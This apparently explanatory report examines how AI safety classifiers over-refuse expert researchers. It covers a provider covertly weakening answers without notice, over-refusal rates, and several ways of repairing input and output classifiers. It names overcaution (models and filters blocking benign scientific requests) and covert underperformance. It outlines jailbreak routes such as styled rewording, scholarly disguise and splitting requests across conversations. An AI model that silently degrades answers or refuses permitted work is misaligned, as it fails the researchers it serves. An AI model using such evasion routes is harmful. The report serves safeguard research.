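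Unlike other experts, people who asked Fable 5 for help developing frontier AI models could get a deliberately weakened answer without being told, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and made these interventions visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and software that calls the model would receive a reason for the refusal, according to an update that the programmer Simon Willison posted.

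In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that it would flag more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers. That is a real trade-off, but hidden weakening is especially bad for experts, who can't appeal a decision they don't know about and may build on an answer the provider has deliberately made worse. Even professional testers struggled to tell which model they were getting, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

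Anthropic has since reported large improvements, though mostly for questions from non-experts. When it announced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks in August, it conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave the same 85% figure, but only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to an Opus model.

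The cybersecurity figure is also hard to interpret. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Those would be the same only if every intervention had been a mistake. Part of the drop came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. This policy change doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling attackers from defenders.

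How much an expert loses when the model switches depends on the two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in Anthropic's tests, while Opus 5, which takes over its flagged biology tasks, scored 29.0%. The original Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so a scientist switched from it to Opus 5 might have lost nothing. These scores are a rough guide, because the test isn't specific to biology and the Fable scores may include some tasks that another model completed.

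Being blocked can also cost experts money. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before the model has produced any output, and legitimate researchers pay on the same terms as anyone else. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

### What to record

A single refusal rate would leave out much of this. Suppose a team follows 100 legitimate research tasks from start to finish and records one outcome for each. The figures are invented.

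| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Full help from the model the researcher chose | 60 |
| Partial or hedged help | 12 |
| Answer from a weaker model, with a notice | 10 |
| Answer from a weaker model, without a notice | 3 |
| Provider block | 8 |
| Model refusal | 3 |
| Agent stopped partway | 4 |

The refusal rate is 11%, but 40 of the researchers didn't get what they asked for. Each row of the table also needs a different fix. The team should break the table down by field, because the total could be acceptable even if almost all the blocked researchers were toxicologists.

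Partial help is easy to overlook and may be as common as refusal. On RefusalBench's benign requests, models refused 20% of the time and gave partial, hedged or redirected answers about another 18%. Such an answer might be complete apart from a needless warning, or leave out the one step the researcher needed. Weidener and colleagues didn't distinguish between these cases, so a team that wants to know how much these answers hinder researchers needs someone from the field to read them.

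When a system switches models, the log should show which model the user chose, which one answered, and whether a notice appeared. Researchers need their own records too. IntuitionLabs (2026) advises life scientists to note exact model identifiers, times and fallback events, and to repeat any analysis with important consequences. Otherwise a laboratory could analyse half its samples with one model and half with another, and mistake the difference for a biological result.

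When a researcher uses an agent, one refusal can end a long job. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a wrongful block, about 40% of jobs would fail (1 − 0.95^10). The actual share would probably be lower, because steps in the same project tend to share vocabulary, so blocks would cluster in the same jobs. Still, a rate that looks tolerable for single questions could make an agent useless. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier protein-design test in which three of six models refused every task. For each abandoned job, the team should record the step where it stopped, which layer blocked it and how much finished work the researcher could keep.

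Counting whole tasks as well as messages helps too. In a message log, a chemist who gets an answer on the third try counts as two blocks and one success, while one who gives up after the first block counts as one block. If enough people give up, the block rate will fall even though the safeguard hasn't improved. A team can check for this by asking experts who have stopped using the system why they left.

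### Experts who reword blocked questions

Many experts will naturally reword a blocked request. According to Anthropic's help page, users who have turned off automatic switching can edit a blocked message and try again.

Suppose the kitchen assistant, which must decline questions about bread, wrongly blocks a pastry cook who asks about a cake made with yeast. The cook learns to leave out the word "yeast", and somebody who wants help with bread may learn to do the same. If so, the two requests will look more alike, because the classifier will have lost a word that was useful, though imperfect, evidence.

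In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and 50 of those hide their purpose behind vague wording. If 1% of the legitimate requests are equally vague, 50 of the 1,049 vague requests are harmful, or about one in 21. If wrongful blocks push more experts into writing vaguely, so that 20% of legitimate requests are vague, the share falls to about one in 400. A reviewer who looks into vague requests would then have to read about 19 times as many to find the same 50, even though the attackers haven't changed anything.

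If experts are refused more often when they say who they are, they may also learn to leave it out, and a careful safeguard then loses the context it most needs. Weidener and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its standing instructions, that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. It refused 62% of a set of benign requests, compared with 42% under the usual instructions. The set had only 12 requests and the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. However, the cyber-defence students were also refused more often when they stated their authorisation.

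Reviewing accounts also becomes harder, because an honest virologist who sends three edited versions of a blocked question, each with less context than the last, leaves a record similar to that of someone hiding their purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who might have been using Claude for biological weapons work. They had obscured their location and purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that single requests in biology can look legitimate even when the larger project is dangerous.

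The effect could grow if developers train the next classifier on recent traffic. Once experts stop using hazard words, a larger share of the remaining requests that contain them will come from beginners and people with bad intentions, and the new classifier may learn to treat those words as an even stronger sign of harm. This is still a prediction, since neither benchmark let anyone reword a request after a refusal, and how often experts do so is unknown.

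Developers can limit the damage by keeping the first version of a blocked request, linking it to any later versions, and making mistakes easy to report. Anthropic takes reports through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button and an appeal form. Anyone collecting legitimate requests for a paired test should also ask contributors whether they have changed how they write since a safeguard first blocked them. If they have, their recent requests will avoid the wording that causes wrongful blocks, and the test will understate how often the safeguard makes this mistake.

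## Repairing the check on the request

A stricter input classifier also blocks more experts, so developers have instead tried four main ways to change what the classifier responds to.

| Repair | How it works | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style neutralisation | A model first rewrites the request in plain language | An extra model call for every request | The rewrite changes the meaning or drops a detail |
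| Matched training | The classifier learns from harmful and legitimate examples in each register | Experts' time and secure handling of harmful examples | The classifier still misjudges registers it never saw |
| Action classification | The classifier judges what the user wants done, and to what | Reference data that someone must keep current | The data are incomplete, or paperwork sounds like laboratory work |
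| Reasoning first | The classifier writes out an analysis before its verdict | Delay and computing | The classifier becomes very confident in its mistakes |

Action classification is the only repair that has had close to a full paired test with academic wording, and that test covered one field and used fixed templates. Most of the evidence for the other repairs comes from tests that left out academic style, legitimate requests, or both.

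### Rewriting the request in plain language

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) had GPT-4.1 reword harmful requests in eleven styles and sent them to 16 models. They then added a step in which GPT-4.1 rewrote each styled request neutrally before it reached the models. The table shows how often a judge labelled the answers harmful, for two sets of requests. The averages weight all 16 models equally.

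| Models and requests | Original wording | Styled | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, HarmBench | 10.5% | 63.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, HarmBench | 9.0% | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| Average, HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| Average, JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

On HarmBench, neutralisation returned the models to roughly where they had been before styling. It would therefore give little protection to a model that often answers harmful requests even when they are plainly worded.

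On JailbreakHub, by contrast, the success rate after neutralisation was far below the original one. That set contains jailbreaks people had already shared, so the rewriting probably removed the jailbreak along with the style. It may also have softened or dropped part of the request. Either would lower the success rate, but a rewriter that drops parts of harmful requests might do the same to legitimate ones.

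Part of the drop from 63% to 14% may come from how successes were counted. On HarmBench, no single style succeeded more than 13.8% of the time, averaged across models, yet the styled average in the table is 36.1%. Both figures can be right only if a request counted as a success when any of its styled versions worked. The neutralised requests may have had fewer chances to succeed.

Most of the eleven styles were emotional, such as fearful, pleading or flattering. The closest to academic writing was "polite/formal", but Panda and Rai describe it as respectful and deferential, which suggests courtesy more than scholarship. Requests in this style succeeded 7.8% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 13.2% for the fearful style, and only 3.3% of requests succeeded in the formal version but not in the original. The formal style therefore added little harm for neutralisation to remove. Simplifying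 academic prose didn't help in Ge and colleagues' tests, so rewording requests plainly may not counter academic disguise.

Neutralisation could easily hurt experts, but Panda and Rai tested only harmful requests, so their results don't show how much. If a rewriter turns the food scientist's "retrogradation of starch" into "bread going stale", the scientist may get a general answer about storage and moisture instead of one about crystallising starch. In medicine or chemistry, a lost qualification could make the answer wrong.

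A developer can avoid that by using the plain version only for the safety decision and sending the original to the main model. This preserves an expert's precise wording, but the main model still receives any disguised request in its original form. The system can also classify both versions and flag the request for closer review when the results differ. This requires an extra classifier call, but the team would know from a disagreement that wording had affected the decision.

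Even a perfect rewriter can't restore a purpose that the user left out. If a developer told it to state the likely purpose, it would have to guess, and the classifier would then judge the guess.

### Training on matched examples

If a team retrains its classifier by adding only the harmful scholarly requests it missed, the classifier will learn to flag scholarly language in general.

Suppose the training set has 50 legitimate requests in academic language, and the team adds 500 harmful ones. About 91% of the academic examples are now harmful, so the classifier can do well in training by treating long noun phrases as a sign of harm, even though nearly everyone who writes that way in real use is harmless. If the team also adds 450 legitimate academic requests, half of the academic examples are harmful. Style then no longer helps the classifier predict the label, as long as half of the plain-language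 examples are harmful too.

The legitimate examples also have to resemble the harmful ones in topic. The 248 closely matched requests that Xue and colleagues used worked much better than about 22,000 ordinary instructions. For a toxicology filter, a few hundred questions from working toxicologists may well be more useful than a huge collection of general science questions.

Developers already collect harmless requests that look dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* describes FakeHarm, a set with 18 types of such requests, including professional contexts, definitions and policy terminology. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks to teach a model the difference between looking like an attack and asking for harm.

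Both methods need a good answer for the model to imitate, so they discard any request that the model won't answer. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, an 8-billion-parameter model had four tries at each request and refused 17.5% of the time. If its refusals were independent, it would have refused all four times on about 0.1% of requests (0.175^4). It did so on 9%, so its refusals were concentrated on certain requests, which the method discarded. The wrongful refusals on those requests most need fixing, so experts should write the missing answers.

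A team training an input classifier needs a label for each request, not an answer, but it can make the same mistake. FakeHarm also drops requests that an existing guard model rates as harmful. If that guard model tends to rate academic wording as harmful, the new classifier won't be trained on the examples that could correct this bias. Having people in the field label the requests avoids this problem.

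The refusals a model learns from should vary too. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) links repetitive safety data to refusals of harmless requests.

Another option is to train a guard to give the same score to different wordings of the same text. Pinneri and Louizos did this without any new human labels. For each of a model's answers, they generated rewordings, combined the guard's scores into one target, and trained the guard to give every version that score. The average share of answers whose verdict changed with rewording fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 8B and from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian 8B. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose by about two percentage points for both guards.

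Using a simple average of the scores as the target gave very steady verdicts, partly because it pushed everything towards "safe", but slightly reduced accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a target that depended on how the scores were spread and usually leaned towards caution.

In legalese and other styles that the guards hadn't seen in training, the repair made all six less likely to change a confident "unsafe" verdict, but it made three more likely to change a confident "safe" one. For Granite Guardian 8B, the share of safe answers with at least one changed verdict rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The repair may therefore stop more harmful text in odd styles but also block more harmless text. It was applied to checks on answers and may not work as well on requests.

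A guard can be consistent but inaccurate if it gives the same wrong verdict on every version of a request. A team could use this kind of training to reduce the effect of wording, and use expert labels to correct the verdicts.

### Judging what the user wants done

A classifier may do better if it ignores how a request sounds and asks what the user wants done. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, built a system like this for chemistry. It sorts requests into four kinds, which aspirin can illustrate:

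- Descriptive: what is aspirin?
- Protective: how should I store it safely?
- Transformative: how do chemists make it?
- Acquisition: where can I buy it?

Transformative and acquisition requests are "operational" because the answer would help someone make or get the compound. A separate part of the system collects evidence about the compound from official registries, its resemblance to controlled substances, and predictions of its effects on the body.

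The action classifier labels a plain and an academic version of each request. If it labels each version descriptive or protective, the system allows the request, whatever the compound. If it labels either version operational, the system stops the request when the evidence flags the compound. When the evidence doesn't flag the compound, the system holds the request for review if the evidence is incomplete or the two labels conflict, and otherwise allows it.

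Shao and colleagues tested the system with 82 compounds that the United States had placed under control after 2016 and 410 reference compounds.

| Requests | Allowed | Held for review | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, risky compounds | 0% | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Operational, reference compounds | 74.9% | 21.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptive or protective, all compounds | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The system stopped or held 25.1% of operational requests about reference compounds, which would be a serious burden for working chemists. Most of these cases came from 86 compounds whose identity or source needed checking, while the system wrongly flagged only 17 based on the evidence. Better records could remove much of the burden without making the system more lenient. Until then, chemists have to wait while someone reviews the held requests.

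The 269 errors on descriptive requests have a simpler cause. They all came from two templates, one about forms for approving the acquisition of a sample and the other about editing a text. Words such as "acquisition" led the classifier to label paperwork as an attempt to get the substance. More training examples of administrative requests might fix this.

Classifying two versions of a request helps because an operational request can pass as harmless only if the classifier misclassifies both. Among 4,920 operational requests that mixed several actions, it misclassified 17 in one version and none in both. The benchmark supplied both versions, but a deployed system would receive one and have to produce the other, which would carry some of the same risks as style neutralisation.

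These results probably overstate how well the system works. The test's 31,488 requests were made by combining 492 compounds with 64 templates, so they varied far less than that many separately written requests would. Shao and colleagues had also examined the templates' wording during development. Their classifier agreed with the intended label for 99.3% of plain versions and 99.9% of academic ones, so the academic wording apparently did little to hide what was being requested. Another method they tried caught 44 of 53 restricted requests in one set but only 31 of 58 in a set with unfamiliar phrasing.

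The evidence about compounds can be out of date too. In a historical test, a version that compared compounds with already controlled ones flagged 57 of the 58 newly controlled compounds that had a familiar core structure, but only 33 of the 49 that had a new one. The approach would also be harder to copy in fields without official lists.

Shao and colleagues also tried three outside classifiers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard blocked or held all 108 requests with academic framing, 72 about risky compounds and 36 about reference compounds. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only the risky compounds. It also restricted most other kinds of wording in that experiment, so academic language may not have caused the restrictions.

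In a separate experiment with different instructions and wordings, the same classifier let through 90.9% of requests about risky compounds and 92.8% of those about controls. It was extremely strict in the other experiment, but in neither did it distinguish much between risky compounds and controls. Llama Guard did worse than chance, restricting 26.0% of the risky requests and 34.1% of the controls. These percentages are rough because each group had only 13 compounds.

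*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written framework instead of a working filter. Experts rate the technical content of a request on five properties and ignore its stated purpose.

| Property | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the answer carry out? |
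| Offensive risk | How much harm could the attack do? |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise would the answer supply? |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve someone's security? |
| Expected frequency | How often do legitimate users ask for this? |

An organisation can turn the ratings into rules. The strictest example from Linder and colleagues allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Academic wording shouldn't affect any of the five ratings, as long as the rater understands what the request would do.

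Linder and colleagues were responding to cases in which three leading models refused a request with one introduction but carried it out with another. They are right that a claim of good intent is weak evidence, because attackers can make it too. An admission of bad intent is much better evidence, since honest users have little reason to invent one. A practical policy might ignore reassuring statements but still act on alarming ones.

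The framework also helps to separate requests that standard lists of attack techniques group together. For example, making a program start automatically is routine on a Windows computer, but Linder and colleagues rate it as riskier, more complex and rarer on some network equipment.

The paper doesn't report how many harmful requests the framework would miss or how many legitimate ones it would block. Nobody has automated the ratings, and experts disagreed about some of them, especially how common a request is. That rating could also count against specialists in small fields, whose routine requests may look rare. And because the framework is applied to one request at a time, it can miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts.

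### Letting the classifier reason first

So far, there is only weak evidence that classifiers detect more harmful requests disguised in jargon when they reason before deciding. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, one to write out its reasoning before the verdict and the other to give only the verdict.

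Na scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The Llama version with reasoning scored 81.35 out of 100, and the version without it scored 81.42. Na's classifier, LeanGuard, produces no reasoning and scored 82.90, using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. LeanGuard has a different design from the Llama model, so comparing the two Llama versions gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

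The reasoning may have made so little difference because the classifier's verdict was already set. When Na had a reasoning guard write its analysis again, the final verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. The model's internal state also indicated the final verdict from early in the analysis.

Reasoning can be a disadvantage when a provider wants very few wrongful blocks. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that reasoning improved overall accuracy. At its normal setting, the reasoning version of their trained safety classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they allowed it to flag only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 40.0% for the version without reasoning. Na found a similar gap, with LeanGuard at 44.8% and a reasoning guard at 10.1%.

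Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. As a classifier reasons, its scores tend to move towards 0 or 100%. In one example, its estimate of the chance that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Once wrong verdicts have the same extreme scores as correct ones, no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the advantage of each.

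More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS Safeguard at three levels of reasoning effort in *AdaGuard*. Its average F1 was 90.5 at low effort, 90.0 at medium and 82.0 at high, while the average delay grew from 8 to 63 seconds. Shao and colleagues had a model fill in a structured analysis of each chemical request before classifying it. The model recognised 95% of transformative requests, up from 75%, but only 65% of descriptive ones, down from 95%, much like the filter in the worked example that only became stricter.

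Reasoning looks more useful when a classifier applies an unfamiliar written policy. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted the rule that an unsafe text had broken, making "safe" the correct verdict. A small Qwen model changed its verdict 64% of the time without reasoning and 82% of the time with it. In AdaGuard, reasoning raised F1 on policies absent from training from 86.6 to 88.2. When the classifier could choose which policies to reason about, it reached the same score with about a third less delay.

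Some of the benefit may not depend on written reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces it with a short series of internal calculations and scores 94.05, against 93.97 for a guard that writes its reasoning. In six of nine comparisons in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a similar classifier beat the written-reasoning model used to train it. These methods save time, but they leave the reviewer no explanation to read unless the system reconstructs one. If Na is right that written reasoning mostly justifies a decision already made, that explanation may be less informative than it looks.

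None of these studies tested scholarly disguise. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help much, and expects it to help more with policies that take several steps to apply. Reasoning could also help more with a dense request that spreads one action across a long paragraph. A team can test this by running its paired test with reasoning on and off, setting the threshold for each so that both wrongly block the same share of legitimate requests.

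### Checking citations

Looking up the studies cited in a request can expose invented ones used to support a harmful request. But it doesn't establish whether the request is harmful, because a dangerous request can cite a real paper and a harmless one can cite a paper that doesn't exist.

Honest users will often cite papers that don't exist, because language models invent references even in ordinary use. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes citations whose authors, title and venue all look plausible but don't belong to any one publication. A student who copies a chatbot's reading list may not know that it contains such citations. Professionals make the same mistake, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites research on 300 papers with hallucinated references at computational linguistics conferences.

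Automatic checks also make many mistakes. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It couldn't tell an invented work from a real one missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), researchers who rechecked suspicious references had to search for 46 of them by hand. A safeguard that blocked unverified citations would therefore stop some people whose references are obscure, very new or slightly misspelled.

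A check for harm seems to work better than a check for authenticity. *The Dark Side of Trust* tested both as instructions to models that received harmful requests with citations. The average share of safe responses rose from 11% to 52% with the authenticity check and to 74% with the harm check. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The test included no legitimate requests, so some of the gain may have come from models refusing more requests of all kinds.

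Looking up references is still useful for accuracy, since a model shouldn't base an answer on a study that doesn't exist. To judge safety, a reviewer can assume that every cited paper is real and says exactly what the user claims, then ask whether the answer would be safe to give. Real references don't make an unsafe answer safe, and if the answer is safe, a false reference is a reason to correct the user rather than block the request.

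## Checking the answer instead of the question

An output classifier reads the answer, so it can judge directly whether that answer is safe to give. People can ask why bread goes stale in casual English, in the language of a food science journal, or with a page of invented references, but any answer that explains it has to describe what happens to the starch. Similarly, an answer to a harmful request is only useful if it contains the harmful information, however innocent the request looked.

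Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found some support for checking the answer when they tested classifiers they had built at Anthropic. Their output classifier did better on attacks with disguises the input classifier hadn't seen in training than on attacks with familiar disguises. They suggest that a new disguise can still lead to a familiar kind of answer. They also think some disguises made the answers worse, and that this made the answers look suspicious. This second effect would help less with academic wording, which probably doesn't make a capable model's answers much worse.

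Output checks seem to work best on top of input checks. In a sample of attacks by human testers, about 14% succeeded when the model had only its safety training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of these attacks, probably because many testers had changed the question so much that the answer no longer helped.

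### What an answer can still hide

A scholarly question tends to get a scholarly answer, so a classifier that handles technical prose badly may misjudge both the question and the answer. Sharma and colleagues built a pair of classifiers to block help with chemical weapons. The pair wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder, graduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

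An answer can also be as dual-use as the question. A pharmacology student and a would-be poisoner would read the same good account of how captopril was developed from snake venom. An output classifier has better evidence than an input classifier of what the reader will learn, but no better evidence of what the reader will do with it.

Several harmless answers can also add up to a harmful one. Someone could ask the kitchen assistant, which must not discuss bread, what starch is made of, why cooked starch firms up as it cools, and how cold affects that process. No answer would need to mention bread, but together they would explain most of why bread goes stale. A classifier that reads the whole conversation might detect this, but not if the person asks each question in a separate conversation. Safeguards would then need to use context from all of them, and OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra it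 improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations.

### How Anthropic built its classifiers

Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which topics are allowed and which are restricted. The chemistry version, for example, allows explanations of household chemicals and restricts help with purifying controlled ones. A model without safety training then wrote requests on both allowed and restricted topics, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals, added translations, rewordings and known attack techniques, and trained the classifiers on the results. A team worried about harmful requests disguised as scholarship could add academic versions of both the harmful and the harmless examples to the training data.

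Training on examples from the list of allowed topics improved detection by over 40%, because a classifier that recognises harmless requests can be stricter with the rest without blocking more people. The chemistry topics on the published list are mostly everyday, industrial or school-level, which may be another reason the classifiers did so badly on graduate-level questions. When Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks in August 2026, it began by rewriting the constitution, with expert advice, to describe benign uses in more detail.

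The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold, so a user may see the beginning of a harmful answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 1.17% it stopped the answer too late. During the human testing, a software fault also let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testers should check what the user actually receives, not just whether the classifier flagged the answer.

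Stopping an answer midway is also unpleasant for legitimate users, who lose the rest of it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they still pay for the part the model produced before the block.

### What the first version achieved

In the best-known result, an estimated 183 active testers spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype and failed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

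An improved version for chemical weapons was far more practical. It blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, this test used automated combinations of attack techniques, and no human testers tried to beat this system. The two most impressive claims, that thousands of hours of human effort failed and that few users noticed, are therefore about different systems. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

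The 0.38-point figure also understates the burden on people who ask about chemistry. In 1,000 conversations about harmless chemistry, the model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The questions came from ordinary users, so the rate for working chemists may well be higher.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why imperfect protection could still help a lot. Suppose building a weapon takes 50 steps and all of them must succeed. If an unguarded model gives someone a 95% chance at each step, the whole process works about 8% of the time (0.95^50). With a guarded model, they assume the attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail, with a 50% chance of success, on the rest. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and the whole process works about twice in a million tries. The researchers think these assumptions overstate how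 often an attacker would get useful answers, but they acknowledge that the calculation ignores attackers' ability to recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. It also doesn't apply to harms that need only one good answer.

### Judging the answer together with the question

Some answers make no sense without the question. If someone asks whether bread goes stale faster in the fridge, the answer "Yes, much faster" gives an output classifier almost nothing to judge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers exploited this weakness in the earlier design by getting answers that looked harmless on their own. Other attackers scattered a request through a longer text, so the input classifier missed it.

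Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. It took more compute, so they added a lighter first check to select which exchanges need the classifier. The table compares four systems. A "serious failure" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious failures found | Attempts by testers | Production traffic refused |
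|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final version) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version needs much less computation because it uses a probe, a simple calculation on the internal states that the main model produces anyway. The probe screened all the traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 would get the second check and about 50 would end in a refusal. The probe can be overcautious because most of its false alarms only use some extra computing time. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed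 to run the main model.

The evidence that each step improved protection is weaker, because testers found so few serious failures. The difference between one failure and five could easily be chance after allowing for the number of attempts. Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. But the systems also protected different main models. Outside experts, using considerable effort and automated tools, found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, although no tester in the bounty programme did.

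Anthropic describes the final 0.05% refusal rate as refusals of harmless queries, down 87% from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, and some of those may have been harmful. Their build of the older design refused 0.073%, so the drop in the table is only about a third.

A rate of 0.05% over all traffic is also a poor guide to the rate for scientists. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A team should test a probe on questions from working researchers before relying on it.

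The academic framing of a request may sway an exchange classifier, which reads the request along with the answer, but it can't sway an output classifier that sees only the answer. A team can test for this by pairing the same answer with plain and scholarly versions of a question and checking whether the exchange classifier's verdict changes. Cunningham and colleagues note that a system could also keep a separate output classifier, which would give some protection if the framing does affect the verdict.

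*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades like this to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a quick check threw out most of the easy cases. OpenAI's first check looks for sensitive topics, which academic wording does little to hide, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harm. But a topic check will send every virologist's question to the second stage. Anthropic's probe sends on less traffic, but a disguised request that it scores as harmless never reaches the second check.

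### Training the model to limit its answer

A model can also control how much detail it gives, instead of choosing between full help and refusal. OpenAI calls this approach safe completions and first used it in GPT-5.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains the reason with two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's earlier o3 model refused the blunt version but fully answered the version phrased as an engineering calculation. When given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the working figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a general circuit model without numbers.

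During training, OpenAI scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The figures below are invented, but they show how this works for a request that calls for some caution.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
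| General explanation without working details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model gets the highest reward for giving the general explanation. Under the older approach, training rewarded it for correctly deciding whether to refuse, so a request that looked legitimate could get a full answer. The user's purpose still matters somewhat, because the policy requires the model to refuse anyone who openly states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

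OpenAI compared the approaches on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. On dual-use requests, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In that pair, safe completions again improved safety on dual-use requests, and the safe answers were slightly more helpful.

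On 620 requests related to biological risks, the two smaller models were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among the larger models' unsafe biology answers, graders rated 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful. This reduction in severity is valuable because a safeguard will always miss some cases.

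The helpfulness scores may overstate how useful the method is to experts. An answer could score 3 out of 4 by offering useful alternatives without doing what the user asked, while a bare refusal scored 1. A licensed fireworks engineer who needs a current and a resistance would get the principles, references and safety advice but not the numbers, which a student might not need. The people OpenAI asked to compare answers also preferred safe completions, but it had recruited them for their record on general office work rather than for expertise in the subjects.

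The pyrotechnics example also doesn't compare plain and technical versions of the same request, and OpenAI didn't report how often the method makes a model answer both equally safely. The later GPT-5.4, which probably had similar training, still gave unsafe answers to 30.2% of the rewritten requests in Galisai and colleagues' benchmark, so limiting detail evidently doesn't solve the problem.

Newer OpenAI models combine safe completions with stricter controls. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It admits that this inconveniences harmless users, who can retry on a weaker model. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

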